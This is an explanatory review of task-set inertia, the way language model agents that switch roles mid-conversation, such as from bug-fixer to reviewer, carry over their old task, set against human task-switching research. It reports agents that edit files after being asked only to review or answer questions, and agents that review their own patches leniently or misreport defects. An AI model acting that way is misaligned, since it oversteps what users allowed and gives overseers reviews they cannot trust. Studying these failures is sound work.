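# Task-set inertia in language model agents whose role changes mid-context

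## What does it mean for a model to carry an old task into a new role?

A task set is the goal, rules and readiness to respond that a person or system has in place for a task. People tend to be slower and make more mistakes just after they change tasks. One explanation from psychology is task-set inertia, in which the old task set stays active for a while and interferes with the new task. Language model agents are language models connected to tools, so they can read files, run commands and change things over many steps. Users often switch an agent from one job to another mid-conversation, which raises the question of whether the old job keeps shaping its behaviour. Researchers have plenty of indirect evidence on this, but little that isolates the cause.

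### A bug fix, then a review

Suppose a company's software counts the whole days between two moments, and a customer reports that the count is wrong when the clocks change. The code divides the elapsed hours by 24 and rounds down. The day the clocks go forward has only 23 hours, so the code misses a day. A coding agent works on the bug for twenty turns. It reads files, reproduces the error, tries a repair that breaks a test, and tries another. It ends with a patch that adds an hour whenever the period includes the spring change, and all the tests pass.

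The patch has a defect that no test covers. The day the clocks go back has 25 hours, but the code still counts midnight to 11:30 p.m. as a full day. The user now tells the agent that it is the reviewer and should read the patch, list the defects and leave every file alone. This message is a role change, an instruction that replaces the agent's current role with another within the same conversation. It changes the agent from an executor, whose job is to produce or change something, to a reviewer, whose job is to judge something and report on it without changing it. Five things could go wrong.

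*It keeps editing.* The agent notices the autumn error and repairs it, although the user asked only for a report. Lim and Neo (2026) observed similar behavior in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a second model take the user's place and ask only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3 created, changed or deleted files in 31 of the 100 continuations, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one continuation, the simulated user asked why the code fell back silently instead of failing, and Kimi K3 changed three files. Nobody had told these models to stop editing, though, and the counts include changes to comments and documentation.

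*It judges by the old goal.* The executor was trying to produce a patch that the company would accept. An agent still working towards that goal will report that the tests pass and the customer's example now works, but it won't consider what happens in autumn. The benchmark *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) has a measure for this kind of failure, called staleness. An agent that fails after a user's goal changes may be bad at the new task or may still be pursuing the old goal, and staleness is meant to identify the second case.

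*The agent favours the patch because it wrote it.* In this case, the agent has fully taken up the goal of reviewing, but it lets the autumn error pass in its own code when it would have reported the same error in a colleague's.

*The model keeps the old output format.* For twenty turns it ended its messages with a short note on what had changed and how the tests went. Its review has the same format and doesn't list defects. A human reader would ask again, but an automated pipeline that looks for a list might record zero defects.

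*The agent simply reviews worse.* Thousands of lines of command output now follow the customer's wording, and the agent loses track of the fact that the complaint was about clock changes in general. This does not bias the review towards approval, and the agent might just as well report defects that do not exist. *LLM Task Interference* (2024), an early study of how earlier tasks in a conversation affect later ones, found that different models got worse after different task switches, and that being large did not protect a model.

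An empty review would not show whether the agent was still trying to get its patch accepted, was being lenient towards its own code, or had lost track of the bug report.

### What the model receives

A model's context is all the text it is given when it produces its next output, including earlier turns and tool results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex builds this context. The program around the model sends it a prompt, and the model either answers or requests a tool call, such as a command that prints a file. If it requests a tool call, the program runs it, adds the request and the result to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt again. When the user writes a new message, the prompt also includes the earlier messages and tool calls. The model therefore reads its own previous outputs each time it produces a new one.

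Each message has a type that shows whether it comes from the system, the user, the assistant (the model itself) or a tool. OpenAI adds a type for developers. The type also affects how much weight an instruction should get. In Codex, system messages get the most weight, followed by developer, user and then assistant messages.

Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes much the same arrangement for the Claude models. The interface is stateless, so by default it keeps nothing between requests and the developer sends the full history each time. Developers can write the assistant messages in that history themselves. Researchers make heavy use of this, and can prefill a history in which the model appears to have spent twenty turns fixing a bug that it never worked on.

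A role change adds to the context without removing anything. According to Bolin, Codex handles changed settings the same way, appending a new message where possible and leaving the earlier ones unchanged, partly so that the provider can reuse computation from the unchanged beginning. So the reviewer in the example receives a request to fix a bug, then twenty turns of bug fixing, and a few words about reviewing only at the very end.

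A model's task set, if the term applies to models at all, cannot outlast the context, because the model has nowhere else to keep the old task. Training fixed its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and an ordinary conversation does not change them. Song (2026) points out in *Cross-Context Review* that a new session has no memory of an earlier one, no matter how much time has passed. When a person switches tasks, the earlier work still affects their brain, but a model in a new session, whose context contains none of the earlier conversation, has no such residue.

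Any carry-over has to pass through the text in the context or through internal states computed from it. Providers store the internal states that a model has computed from the beginning of a prompt to avoid recomputing them, but the same text would produce the same states anyway. Codex also compacts long conversations, replacing the history with a shorter list of items. One item is encrypted and, in Bolin's description, preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. An old task could survive there in a form that no user can read. An agent may also leave notes in files that a later session loads. Both the encrypted item and the notes derive from the earlier text.

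Text about a finished task could affect the next one because language models pick up patterns from examples in their context. A model that receives five questions, each with a one-word answer, will probably answer the sixth in one word, even with no instruction to do so and no change to its weights. An agent's earlier turns can also act as examples. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* that agents imitate their own previous responses, and that this hurts their performance when a situation requires a different response. They ran agents in eight environments, including mazes and web shopping. The small model Qwen3-8B scored 54.4 on average with its complete history and 68.9 when the program periodically cleared most of it. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 64.6 to 71.1. The task stayed the same throughout, so these results concern imitation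 within a task, but they suggest why twenty turns of reading, editing and testing might make another edit more likely, even after an instruction to stop.

### Carry-over and its possible causes

Carry-over is any observed influence of the earlier task on behaviour after a switch, whatever its cause. One could test for it in the example by giving the same model the same patch and review instruction, with and without the twenty earlier turns, and comparing its behaviour. If the agent edits files just as often in a fresh session, its editing shows a general tendency to edit rather than carry-over. This is plausible, since Lim and Neo note that the maker of Kimi K3 suspects that training on long tasks caused the model's excessive initiative.

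Task-set inertia is one explanation of carry-over. According to this explanation, a representation of the old goal and its rules, computed from the earlier turns, still steers the output after a new instruction has replaced them. This is a much stronger claim than that earlier turns affect the output, because it specifies a cause.

Several papers blur the difference by using "inertia" as a name for the behaviour itself. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) defines contextual inertia as a tendency to stick to earlier reasoning when new instructions arrive, and measures it by the similarity between a model's final answer and its previous response. The similarity was about as high when the earlier response was misleading or wrong, which looks more like copying than pursuing a goal. In *Overcoming State Inertia*, Liao (2025) describes models that keep acting on a user's stated love of spicy food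 even though the user now has a stomach ache. Here an outdated fact persists with no change of role, and neither this result nor the similarity result requires an old task set to explain it.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested something closer to a mid-context role change by having agents pursue one goal for a while and then switch to another. The newer models consistently identified the new goal, but several still drifted from it. An agent may therefore correctly state that it is now a reviewer and still fail to act as one.

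The rival explanations would each produce some of the same failures.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes models that rate the same work more favourably when the conversation makes it appear to be their own. This bias would explain a lenient review, but not unrequested edits or a review in the wrong format.

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gave models mathematics problems one piece at a time, with and without their own earlier replies in the context. The user's messages were identical. Keeping the replies lowered GPT-4o-mini's success at the final turn from 90% to 69%, and Mistral-7B's from 35% to 6%. Llama-4 Scout also did worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. These are older and mostly small models. Keeping the replies also makes the context longer, so the experiment does not show that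 their content caused the drop. With its own replies in view, Mistral-7B tended to keep asking for more information at the last turn, when it already had everything it needed; without them, it answered. This would have looked like task-set inertia if the task had changed just before that turn, but the task was the same throughout.

**Conflicting instructions.** Suppose the opening system message tells the agent to keep working until the bug is gone, and the user later asks it to leave the files alone. System messages outrank user messages, so an agent that edits anyway may be resolving the conflict as it was trained to. On recent Claude models, developers can avoid this by adding a system message partway through the conversation, which has the same authority as the opening one.

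A model that carries an old task into a new role may reasonably believe that the old goal still holds. A user who asked for a bug fix and then a review presumably still wants the bug fixed, and reviews usually serve that end. When a user in Lim and Neo's audits asked about a better way to handle software builds, Kimi K3 noted in its reasoning that this was a question but "might be inviting a solution", then edited the file. The model may have guessed poorly at what the user meant, but it was interpreting the present request, so an old task set need not have been involved. An explicit ban on editing removes this justification for edits. It has less effect on the standard the model judges by, because a reviewer can still sensibly take "defects" to mean problems that would keep the company from accepting the patch.

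An agent can also seem to favour its own patch when it is only repeating a misreading. If it took "when the clocks change" to mean spring while writing the patch, it will read the phrase the same way while reviewing, and could miss the autumn error even if it is impartial. *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) points out that a review based on the interpretation behind the patch cannot detect errors in that interpretation.

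These causes can operate together, and in an ordinary coding session they usually would.

### Agents that check their own work

*Large Language Model-based Data Science Agent* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) surveys designs in which a single agent does everything and others in which one agent writes code and another reviews it. The single-agent design is simple, and the reviewer already has the files and requirements. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes a working example of a single agent switching from writer to reviewer. After the agent submits a patch, the program inserts a message that makes it "a hostile, meticulous reviewer of your own work", up to three times per run. The message also tells the agent to derive the correct behaviour from the original issue before looking at the patch again. This is a sensible precaution against the reviewer repeating the writer's misreading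 of the issue, but it may do nothing about the other causes.

If the old role distorts the review, the company in the example gets a clean report that raises confidence in the patch but adds little information. The remedy depends on the cause. Clearer instructions would help if messages conflict, and a shorter history would help if the context is too long. If the agent favours its own work, presenting the patch as a user's message could reduce that bias. A fresh session addresses all of these causes at once by removing the whole history, but it also discards any useful knowledge the agent had gathered.

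Anthropic's *Best practices* recommends reviewing code in a fresh session because Claude will not be biased towards code it has just written. The evidence for a benefit is weaker than this advice suggests. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Fresh sessions scored 28.6% and a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, on a measure that combines the share of reports that were right with the share of errors found. That difference could easily be due to chance. Anthropic also warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, so a longer list of defects does not prove that a review was better.

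## What happens when people switch tasks?

When people switch from one simple task to another, they respond more slowly at first, usually by a fraction of a second. Psychologists have measured this delay since the 1920s, but they still disagree about how much of it comes from the old task.

### From columns of numbers to single trials

In 1927 Arthur Jersild gave people columns of two-digit numbers. For some columns they did the same calculation on every number, such as adding 6. For others they alternated, adding 6 to one number and subtracting 3 from the next. The alternating columns took longer, and the extra time grew when Jersild made the arithmetic harder, with 17 to add and 13 to subtract (Rubinstein, Meyer and Evans, 2001, *Executive Control of Cognitive Processes in Task Switching*). Half a century later Spector and Biederman printed "+3" or "–3" beside each number, and the extra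 time shrank markedly, probably because people no longer had to remember what to do next.

Jersild's comparison is flawed because people have to keep two tasks in mind when working down an alternating column but only one for a uniform column. Meiran (1996), in *Reconfiguration of Processing Mode Prior to Task Performance*, points out that the difference between the columns therefore mixes the effect of switching with the effect of heavier demands on memory and attention.

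Rogers and Monsell avoided this problem in *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks* (1995). They showed people pairs of characters, such as a letter beside a digit. People pressed a key to say whether the digit was odd or even, or whether the letter was a consonant or a vowel. The task changed on every second trial, in the order AABBAABB, and the pair's position on the screen showed which task to do. Half the trials therefore switched tasks and half repeated the previous task, but people had to remember both tasks throughout.

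In this design, called alternating runs, a longer pause before a trial gives people more time to prepare for the new task but also gives the old task more time to fade, so the two effects are hard to tell apart. Meiran separated them by randomizing the task order and showing a cue before each trial. People saw a target in one of the four quadrants of a square, and a pair of arrows told them whether to judge its vertical or horizontal position. Nobody could prepare for a particular task until the arrows appeared, so Meiran could vary the preparation time while holding constant the time since the last response. More time to prepare still reduced the switch cost.

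Cues introduced a new problem, which Graham and Lavric describe in *Preparing to switch languages versus preparing to switch tasks*. If each task has only one cue, the cue repeats whenever the task does, and people process a repeated cue faster. Many researchers now give each task two cues and never show the same one twice in a row. In one experiment that separated cue changes from task changes, a new cue slowed people considerably even when the task stayed the same, and changing the task as well added almost nothing. An instruction that interrupts a run of trials also slows the next response, even when the instruction is to continue the same task, and slows it more when the task changes.

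### Calculating a switch cost

The switch cost for a task B is a subtraction between trials in the same block:

switch cost = (mean response time for B after A) – (mean response time for B after B)

Suppose someone classifies digits in 760 milliseconds (ms) just after classifying a letter, and in 640 ms just after classifying another digit. The switch cost is 120 ms. If the same person needs only 590 ms in a block of nothing but digit trials, the mixing cost is 50 ms, the extra time a repeated task takes when the block includes two tasks. Comparing the switch trials with the single-task block, roughly as Jersild did, would give 170 ms without showing that only 120 ms of it depends on switching.

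Researchers calculate switch costs for errors in the same way. In an experiment from *Task switching promotes switch readiness* (Mendl, Bratzke and Dreisbach, 2026), 51 people compared numbers with 153 or judged whether letters were closer to A or to Z. They took 739 ms on average after a switch and 628 ms after a repetition, a switch cost of 111 ms. Their error rates were 5.9% after a switch and 4.3% after a repetition, a cost of 1.6 percentage points, so they nearly always did the right task correctly even straight after a switch.

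### Does the old task persist, or does the new one take time?

Allport, Styles and Hsieh proposed task-set inertia in 1994. One of their experiments used displays containing several copies of one digit. People judged either the value of the digit or the number of copies, either as odd or even or as more or less than five. Alternating between two of these tasks added about 1,100 ms to each response, compared with doing one task repeatedly. This figure includes the mixing cost. The cost was about the same whether one aspect of the task changed or both did. Allport and colleagues reasoned that a bigger change should have taken longer if a control process had to set up each new aspect.

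The task-set inertia hypothesis is that doing a task strengthens the rules linking what a person sees to how they respond, and may suppress competing rules. The strengthened rules stay partly active afterwards and interfere with the next task. This interference should be worst when the two tasks use similar materials and responses.

A further experiment supported this. People alternated between reading colour words and judging the size of digits, two tasks with nothing in common, and after some practice their switch costs approached zero. They then spent time naming the ink colour of words and counting digits. When they returned to the original pair of tasks, their switch costs were large. The instructions for that pair had not changed, but people had now practised different tasks on the same words and digits.

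Rogers and Monsell attributed switch costs to reconfiguration, the work of putting the new task set in place. In their account, people can do part of this work in advance if they know what is coming and have time. The rest has to wait until the next item appears, because only the item can trigger it. Rubinstein and colleagues divided the work into two steps, changing the goal and activating the new rules. In their experiments, complicated rules increased the switch cost, cues reduced it, and the size of each effect did not depend much on the other. One would expect this pattern if cues help people change the goal and complicated rules slow the separate step of activating the rules.

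Meiran illustrates the disagreement with a person who alternates between swimming and running. On the reconfiguration account, the delay before a run is the time the person spends putting on running shoes. On the carry-over account, the person sets off at once but runs badly because they are still wearing flippers.

Rogers and Monsell found that longer pauses reduced the switch cost when every pause in a block had the same length, but not when the lengths varied unpredictably. An old task set that simply fades should fade in either case, whereas active preparation could plausibly depend on knowing how much time there will be. Meiran was not fully convinced, because a fixed pause also helps people anticipate when the next item will appear. The cued experiments are better evidence that people prepare, because they hold the time since the old task constant, but they do not rule out fading. In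 later experiments that varied the pause before the cue, when people could not yet prepare for a specific task, switch costs fell modestly as that pause grew to three seconds.

### The cost that preparation leaves behind

Preparation reduces the switch cost only up to a point. In Rogers and Monsell's experiments, the cost fell as the pause increased to 600 ms, but a large cost remained even at 1,200 ms. Graham and Lavric had 48 bilingual people switch between naming pictures and categorising them. Lengthening the preparation time from 50 to 800 ms cut the switch cost by about 63%, and a further 375 ms reduced it no further. *Reconfiguration of task-set* (Monsell, Yeung and Azuma, 2000) likewise describes a cost that preparation reduces but does not usually eliminate. Psychologists call what is left the residual cost. One team almost eliminated it by removing the cue before the item appeared,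 but Lavric's group could not reproduce the result with the same method.

Inertia could explain the residual cost if preparation cannot completely suppress the old task set. Rogers and Monsell instead attributed the cost to the part of reconfiguration that has to wait for the item. To decide between these explanations, they ran blocks in which the task changed only on every fourth trial. Hubner et al. (2001) describe inertia in its original form as interference that fades slowly over several trials, so the second response after a switch, and perhaps the third, should still have been somewhat slow. However, only the first response was slower, and responses on the second, third and fourth trials were almost equally fast.

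This is strong evidence against the old task set fading slowly, at least when people know that the new task will continue. When switches come at random, people recover more gradually, perhaps because they commit less fully to a task that may end at any moment. Inertia could also still explain the results if doing the new task once is enough to overwrite the old task set, but it would then be a much briefer effect than Allport and colleagues first thought.

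People may also fail to prepare on some trials. If so, response times after a long pause should be a mixture, some as fast as on a repetition and others as slow as on a switch with no warning. The observed times fit such a mixture well. Incentives to prepare made only a modest difference, so lack of effort is unlikely to be the only reason people fail to prepare.

The items may bring the old task back. Wylie and Allport (2000), in *Task switching and the measurement of "switch costs"*, found that the switch cost depended heavily on how often people had previously responded to the same items under the current rules and under the competing ones. On this view, the old task doesn't need to stay active, because seeing a familiar item is enough to revive it. Graham and Lavric looked for this effect with their pictures. The task people had last done with a picture affected their response to it,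 but by about the same amount whether they were switching tasks or repeating one. The effect therefore could not explain the switch cost, although it did show that particular items stay associated with past tasks.

### Why switching to the easier task can cost more

In the Stroop task, people see a colour word printed in ink of another colour, such as "red" in blue, and name the ink colour. Most adults find it much easier to read the word. Surprisingly, Allport and colleagues found that switching to the easier task slowed people more than switching to the harder one. When the next word appeared 20 ms after the last response, people who switched from naming ink to reading words were about 180 ms slower than people who had just read another word. When it appeared after 1,100 ms, they were still about 135 ms slower. Switching from reading words to naming ink added almost no delay.

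Inertia can explain this. A person naming the ink has to give that task extra support and suppress the habit of reading. Swainson, Prosser and Yamaguchi describe a model by Allport and Wylie in which both persist into the next trial. Switching to reading is then harder because the person was just suppressing it. Switching to naming ink doesn't have this problem, because reading a word takes little effort and requires little suppression of anything else.

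Rubinstein and colleagues object to the last step. People read words more slowly when they alternated between reading words and naming ink colours than when they alternated between reading black words and naming colour patches. Naming therefore competed with reading in the first case, and people should have had to support reading and suppress naming. Switching back to naming should then have slowed them, but it did not. People also showed a switch cost between black words and colour patches, which share no features that could cause interference.

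The direction of the asymmetry varies. Rubinstein and colleagues' results suggest that activating the rules takes longer when people switch from a familiar task to an unfamiliar one. Graham and Lavric note that the asymmetry is less consistent when bilingual people switch languages. In one study, the same people showed it clearly when switching tasks but not when switching languages.

A fairer test keeps the tasks the same and changes only how recently people have practised them. Four experiments did this with pairs of letters and digits, which people either used for a kind of arithmetic on the alphabet or compared by shape. In two of the experiments, switching to the more recently practised task impaired performance more. This favours inertia, because the less practised task would have needed more support, and that support would have lingered after the switch. In the third, the effect appeared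 only when an item from the recent practice followed another such item, which none of the existing theories predicted. In the fourth, people had the chance to prepare for the switch, and the effect of recent practice disappeared. So inertia probably contributes to the impairment from switching, but preparation can counteract it, and the two explanations are less separate than they first appeared.

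### Returning to a task just left

Mayr and Keele used three tasks to test how easily people return to one they recently left. They compared the last response in the order A, B, A with the last in the order C, B, A. Both responses follow a switch from B to A, but people were slower in A, B, A, although they had done task A more recently.

Mayr and Keele concluded from this result that people suppress a task in order to leave it, and that the suppression is still there when they return. They called this backward inhibition. The result is hard to explain by lingering activation of recent tasks alone, which should have made task A easier to resume. Reconfiguration time does not explain it either, because both sequences end with the same switch from B to A. Backward inhibition is also a form of carry-over, but it makes the old task harder to resume instead of easier.

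By 2003 the evidence no longer favoured a single cause of the switch cost. Monsell's review *Task switching* (2003) attributed it both to the time reconfiguration takes and to carry-over, meaning lingering activation and inhibition. The review also distinguished short-lived from long-term carry-over.

### Does switching make people readier to switch?

Mendl and colleagues asked whether switching tasks also leaves people more ready to switch again, apart from any persistence of the particular tasks. Earlier work had found smaller switch costs just after a switch, but this may be because the task being resumed was still active. In the order A, B, A, people return to task A only two trials after last using it.

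To avoid this problem, the researchers grouped the trials in pairs. People did two tasks, paused for as long as they liked, and then did two more. The switch cost was 88 ms after a pair that contained a switch and 134 ms after a pair that repeated one task. In a second experiment, which removed a link between each task and one hand, the costs were 30 ms and 115 ms. When people could choose their next task, they also switched more often after a pair with a switch than after a pair without one (29% against 18% in the first experiment, and 44% against 34% in the second).

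The pauses averaged only about half a second, which is too short to be sure that the earlier tasks had faded. A comparison of particular sequences is more convincing. When people did task B twice, paused, did task A, and then returned to B, their switch costs were among the highest. If recent tasks simply stayed active, this switch should have been especially easy, because people had just done B twice. Repeating a task made people worse at switching, even when they were switching back to that task.

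The evidence that this readiness to switch extends to new tasks is weaker. Mendl and colleagues had people either switch between two tasks or repeat one, then tested them on two different tasks. The switch cost was 116 ms after a switch and 144 ms after a repetition, a difference that could be due to chance. In the last experiment, people chose to switch between the new tasks 28% of the time after a switch and 25% after a repetition, a small but statistically significant difference. The researchers also could not tell whether a mode of switching passively persists or people actively prepare for more of what they have just met, so the dispute between inertia and reconfiguration applies to the readiness to switch as well.

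### What transfers to a language model

These experiments measure small delays in people who know what to do and usually do it. An agent that keeps editing files after being told to stop is failing in a different way, and delays measured in milliseconds cannot predict how often that will happen. The participants also never judged their own work, so the experiments cannot show whether an executor favours its own patch. The experiments are more useful for their methods.

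The formula works for a model if error rates replace response times. If a model misses 30% of planted defects when it reviews a patch after fixing a bug, and 22% when it reviews the same patch after reviewing something else, its switch cost is 8 percentage points. Comparing the model that switches with a reviewer in a fresh session would have the same flaw as Jersild's columns, because the two would differ in context length and number of tasks as well as in the switch. People respond slowly after any interruption, which suggests also giving the model that doesn't switch a message telling it to continue in its present role.

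People have the most trouble switching tasks when the new task uses the same items as the old one. An agent that reviews its own patch also works with the same items, since it has just edited the files it is reviewing. A fair test would therefore need to vary whether the agent reviews those files or unfamiliar ones.

A language model works only from the text in its context, so an old task cannot fade while the user is away, and the model cannot use the wait to prepare. To test a model, an experimenter would have to replace Meiran's two time intervals with two stretches of text. Unrelated material before the role change could show whether the old task loses influence with distance, and reasoning between the role change and the start of the new task could show whether preparation helps. The comparison with people would still be loose, because the text of the old task normally stays in the context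 while the model prepares.

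## Does an earlier task affect how a model does the next one?

An earlier task in a conversation can change how well a model does the next one, though not always for the worse. The measured size of the effect depends on what researchers compare it with. Much of the evidence comes from old models, and the strongest newer ones do so well on the same simple tests that an earlier task can't be lowering their scores much.

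### Six summaries, then an algebra question

The experiments in *LLM Task Interference* gave models six turns of one task and then a single question from another. For example, a conversation might contain six news articles, each with a summary, followed by a multiple-choice question in abstract algebra. The researchers filled in the correct answers for the first six turns, so the model appeared to have done the first task perfectly. They did not announce the change of task, but each question came with its own full instructions.

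After the summaries, accuracy on algebra was lower than with no history by 10.37% for GPT-3.5, 7.55% for GPT-4, 19.33% for Llama-7B and 22.56% for Mistral-7B. These are relative changes on a test of only 99 questions. GPT-3.5 answered 31 correctly with no history and about three fewer after the summaries, and the other models each answered four or five fewer. The margins are wide, at ±11.34 points for GPT-3.5 (more than the drop itself), ±4.54 for GPT-4 and ±7.32 for Mistral-7B. An appendix covering the same switch at the same length reports a 3.13% drop for GPT-3.5 and no drop for GPT-4.

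The algebra test was also too hard for most of these models. Each question had four options, so guessing would produce about 25 right answers. With no history, Mistral-7B got 21 and Llama-7B got 28. If a model is already guessing, an earlier task cannot make its algebra worse, but the model can still lose marks by answering in a form that the scoring program cannot read. GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B were prone to this on multiple-choice questions after a switch, so some of the measured interference may come from unreadable answers rather than worse algebra.

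Classifying film reviews as positive or negative is a better test, because it uses over 1,000 reviews and the models are 87% to 92% accurate without an earlier task. Accuracy changed by less than 3% in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and earlier task. The exception was Llama-7B, whose accuracy fell by 5.33% after algebra questions.

Some task switches raised scores. Mistral-7B did 12.24% better at algebra after classifying film reviews, although the gain amounts to only two or three questions. GPT-4's score for answering questions about tweets rose by 25.58% after film reviews. This score measures overlap with a short reference answer, and the film-review history consists of one-word answers, so the history may simply have led GPT-4 to give shorter answers.

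The researchers also wanted a measure that needs no answer key, so that a company could apply it to real conversations. They took the answer a model gives to a question with no history, and calculated how much less likely the model is to give it when the history is there:

sensitivity = average of log [ P(answer | question) / P(answer | question, history) ]

If a model gives its usual answer with probability 0.8 with no history and 0.2 after six summaries, the ratio is 4 and the sensitivity, its natural logarithm, is about 1.4. A sensitivity of zero means the history makes no difference, and a negative one means it makes the usual answer more likely. Llama-7B's sensitivity on algebra was 5.23 after summaries and 9.91 after film reviews, but 31.51 after six algebra questions, when the task hadn't switched. So sensitivity measures how much a history affects a model, even if the task hasn't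 changed or the new answer is no worse.

The researchers also tried randomly generated conversations as the history, to separate the effect of changing tasks from the effect of unrelated text. These conversations didn't affect performance on film reviews, but they changed the algebra scores of both models tested, and Llama-7B's fell most. The researchers still concluded that the change of task was the main cause of the drop in performance, but that conclusion looks too strong for algebra. They also had four chatbots rank how similar the tasks were. The rankings only weakly predicted the drop, whereas in people the similarity between two tasks matters a good deal.

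### No history, or more of the same task?

All of these percentages compare performance after an earlier conversation with performance without one. A psychologist would instead compare algebra after summaries with algebra after more algebra. *Multimodal Task Interference* (2026), which extends the research to models that process images, uses that comparison to isolate the effect of the switch.

It makes a large difference to the older results. Six algebra questions with correct answers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on a seventh by 16.19%, while six summaries lowered it by 10.37%, a gap of about 26.6 points on this relative scale. The figures for all four models, converted into ordinary accuracy, are as follows.

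| Model | No history | After algebra | After summaries | Drop from no history | Drop from algebra history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 31.3% | 36.4% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4 | 58.6% | 58.7% | 54.2% | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Llama-7B | 28.3% | 27.9% | 22.8% | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 21.2% | 28.2% | 16.4% | 4.8 | 11.8 |

The last column is the switch cost in percentage points. For GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B it is more than twice the drop from no history, and for GPT-4 and Llama-7B the choice of baseline hardly matters. (The drops come from unrounded figures.)

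The psychologist's comparison also has a flaw when applied to a language model, because six solved algebra questions give the model six worked examples to imitate. The effect is most obvious when the final task is summarising. Six earlier summaries raised Llama-7B's score by 159%, presumably by showing it what kind of summary scores well. The lack of that help shouldn't be counted as harm caused by switching tasks. The design closest to the experiments on people would give the model three summaries and three algebra questions every time, and vary only which kind came just before the final task.

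A comparison with no history, on the other hand, counts any harm the conversation would have done without a switch as an effect of the switch. That harm can be large. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of writing and coding-style generation tasks. Performance was 39% lower on average when the user revealed the requirements over several turns instead of all at once, even though the task never changed. The requests were deliberately incomplete until the end, so the figure doesn't carry over to a history of finished questions. But an agent's twenty turns on a bug are probably more like a gradually revealed request than a series of finished questions.

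A model's own earlier replies do not necessarily account for most of the harm either. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li (2026) replaced them with neutral text in experiments covering 2,973 conversations, and performance on a normalised scale rose by only 0.027 on average. The effect depended on the task and the model, and models that scored well on single-turn questions did not always perform as well in conversation.

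Newer models have much less trouble with the original test. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) reran two of the switches on ten newer models, one from film reviews to algebra and one from questions about tweets to film reviews. Gemini 3 Pro scored 96.2% and GPT-5 scored 95.8%. Even if both would have scored 100% without the switch, it lowered their scores by only about four percentage points. GLM-4.5V scored 63.5%, but the researchers did not report its score without the switch, so the earlier task may not be the cause. A model that gets nearly every easy question right could still do worse after a switch on a task as hard as reviewing a patch.

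### Recognising a change of subject

Perhaps models do worse after a switch because they fail to recognise it. Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Continuity* with ten models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. They joined the beginning of one real conversation to the beginning of another. Some conversations were questions and answers about Wikipedia topics, and others were casual chats between people with different personas. At each user message after the first, the model had to reply, say whether the user was changing the subject or continuing, and list the relevant earlier messages. The correct list at a join is empty, and the over-carry rate is the share of joins at which the model listed any earlier messages.

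On the Wikipedia questions, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.973 out of 1 for detection, on a measure that penalises both missed changes and false alarms. It over-carried at 0.3% of joins. GPT-4o scored 0.695 for detection but almost never listed an old message at a join. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.622 and over-carried at 88% of joins.

On the persona chats, GPT-4o mini had the best detection score of the ten models, 0.812, and an over-carry rate of 100%. It recognised most of the changes of subject, but in those same replies it marked messages from the old conversation as relevant. Evidently, a model can recognise a switch without setting aside what came before it.

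Opening the new topic with a phrase such as "switching gears" raised every model's detection score, though often only slightly. On the persona chats, o3's score rose from 0.763 to 0.861 and its over-carry rate fell from 31% to 18%, while GPT-4o mini still over-carried at 97% of joins. Most models, including the reasoning models, found changes harder to detect later in a conversation, though the reasoning models' scores declined more gradually. This is a little worrying for an agent that changes role after twenty turns, although an instruction to become a reviewer is a much clearer signal than a question on a new topic.

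The persona that changes in these chats is the user's, and the model is never asked to change its own. As far as the model could tell, it was still talking to the same person, and what someone said earlier about their hobbies might well bear on what they say next about their parents. Some of the over-carrying may therefore be reasonable. Sinha and colleagues also did not grade the replies, so a model may have listed an old message as relevant without letting it affect the answer. It may also have let an old message affect the answer without listing it, which would be worse for the purposes of a review.

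### Rules that change without warning

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person matches each card to one of four others by colour, shape or number. The person isn't told the rule, only whether each match was right, and after a run of cards the rule changes without warning. Psychologists call continued use of the old rule a perseverative error. Several groups have given models this test, with results that look contradictory.

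de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, described the cards in text to six open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The models chose correctly between 27% and 44% of the time, against 70% to 80% for people in earlier studies. Between 31% and 50% of their answers followed the previous rule. These errors did not become rarer as the models saw more cards under the new rule, and accuracy fell as the conversation grew.

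That result could come from random choice rather than from the old task set persisting. The models did not get better at any rule the longer it was in force, so it is doubtful that they had learned the old one. A model choosing at random among the four cards would also pick the old rule's card about a quarter of the time.

Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion, and their experiment shows that step-by-step reasoning explains the difference. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without such reasoning before each answer, and changed the rule after ten correct matches in a row. When the cards were described in text, the models completed an average of 0.3 to 0.5 rules in 64 cards without reasoning and 4.6 to 5.0 with it. Thirty people completed an average of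 4.7. The pattern was the same when the researchers disguised the test as a classification of alien planetary systems, so the models were probably not just repeating what they had read about a famous test.

de Langis and colleagues had deliberately left reasoning out, because the human tests they were copying demand quick responses. This probably explains most of the disagreement. The newer models that Haznitrama and colleagues tested all had reasoning turned on, and on the harder text version seven of the ten completed all eight rules. Those seven went back to a rule that the feedback had already eliminated on fewer than 1% of the turns where they could have. They scored between 0.75 and 0.83 on a measure of how quickly they found each rule. People scored 0.79, or 0.83 if they could see their earlier answers, which is the fairer comparison because models always can.

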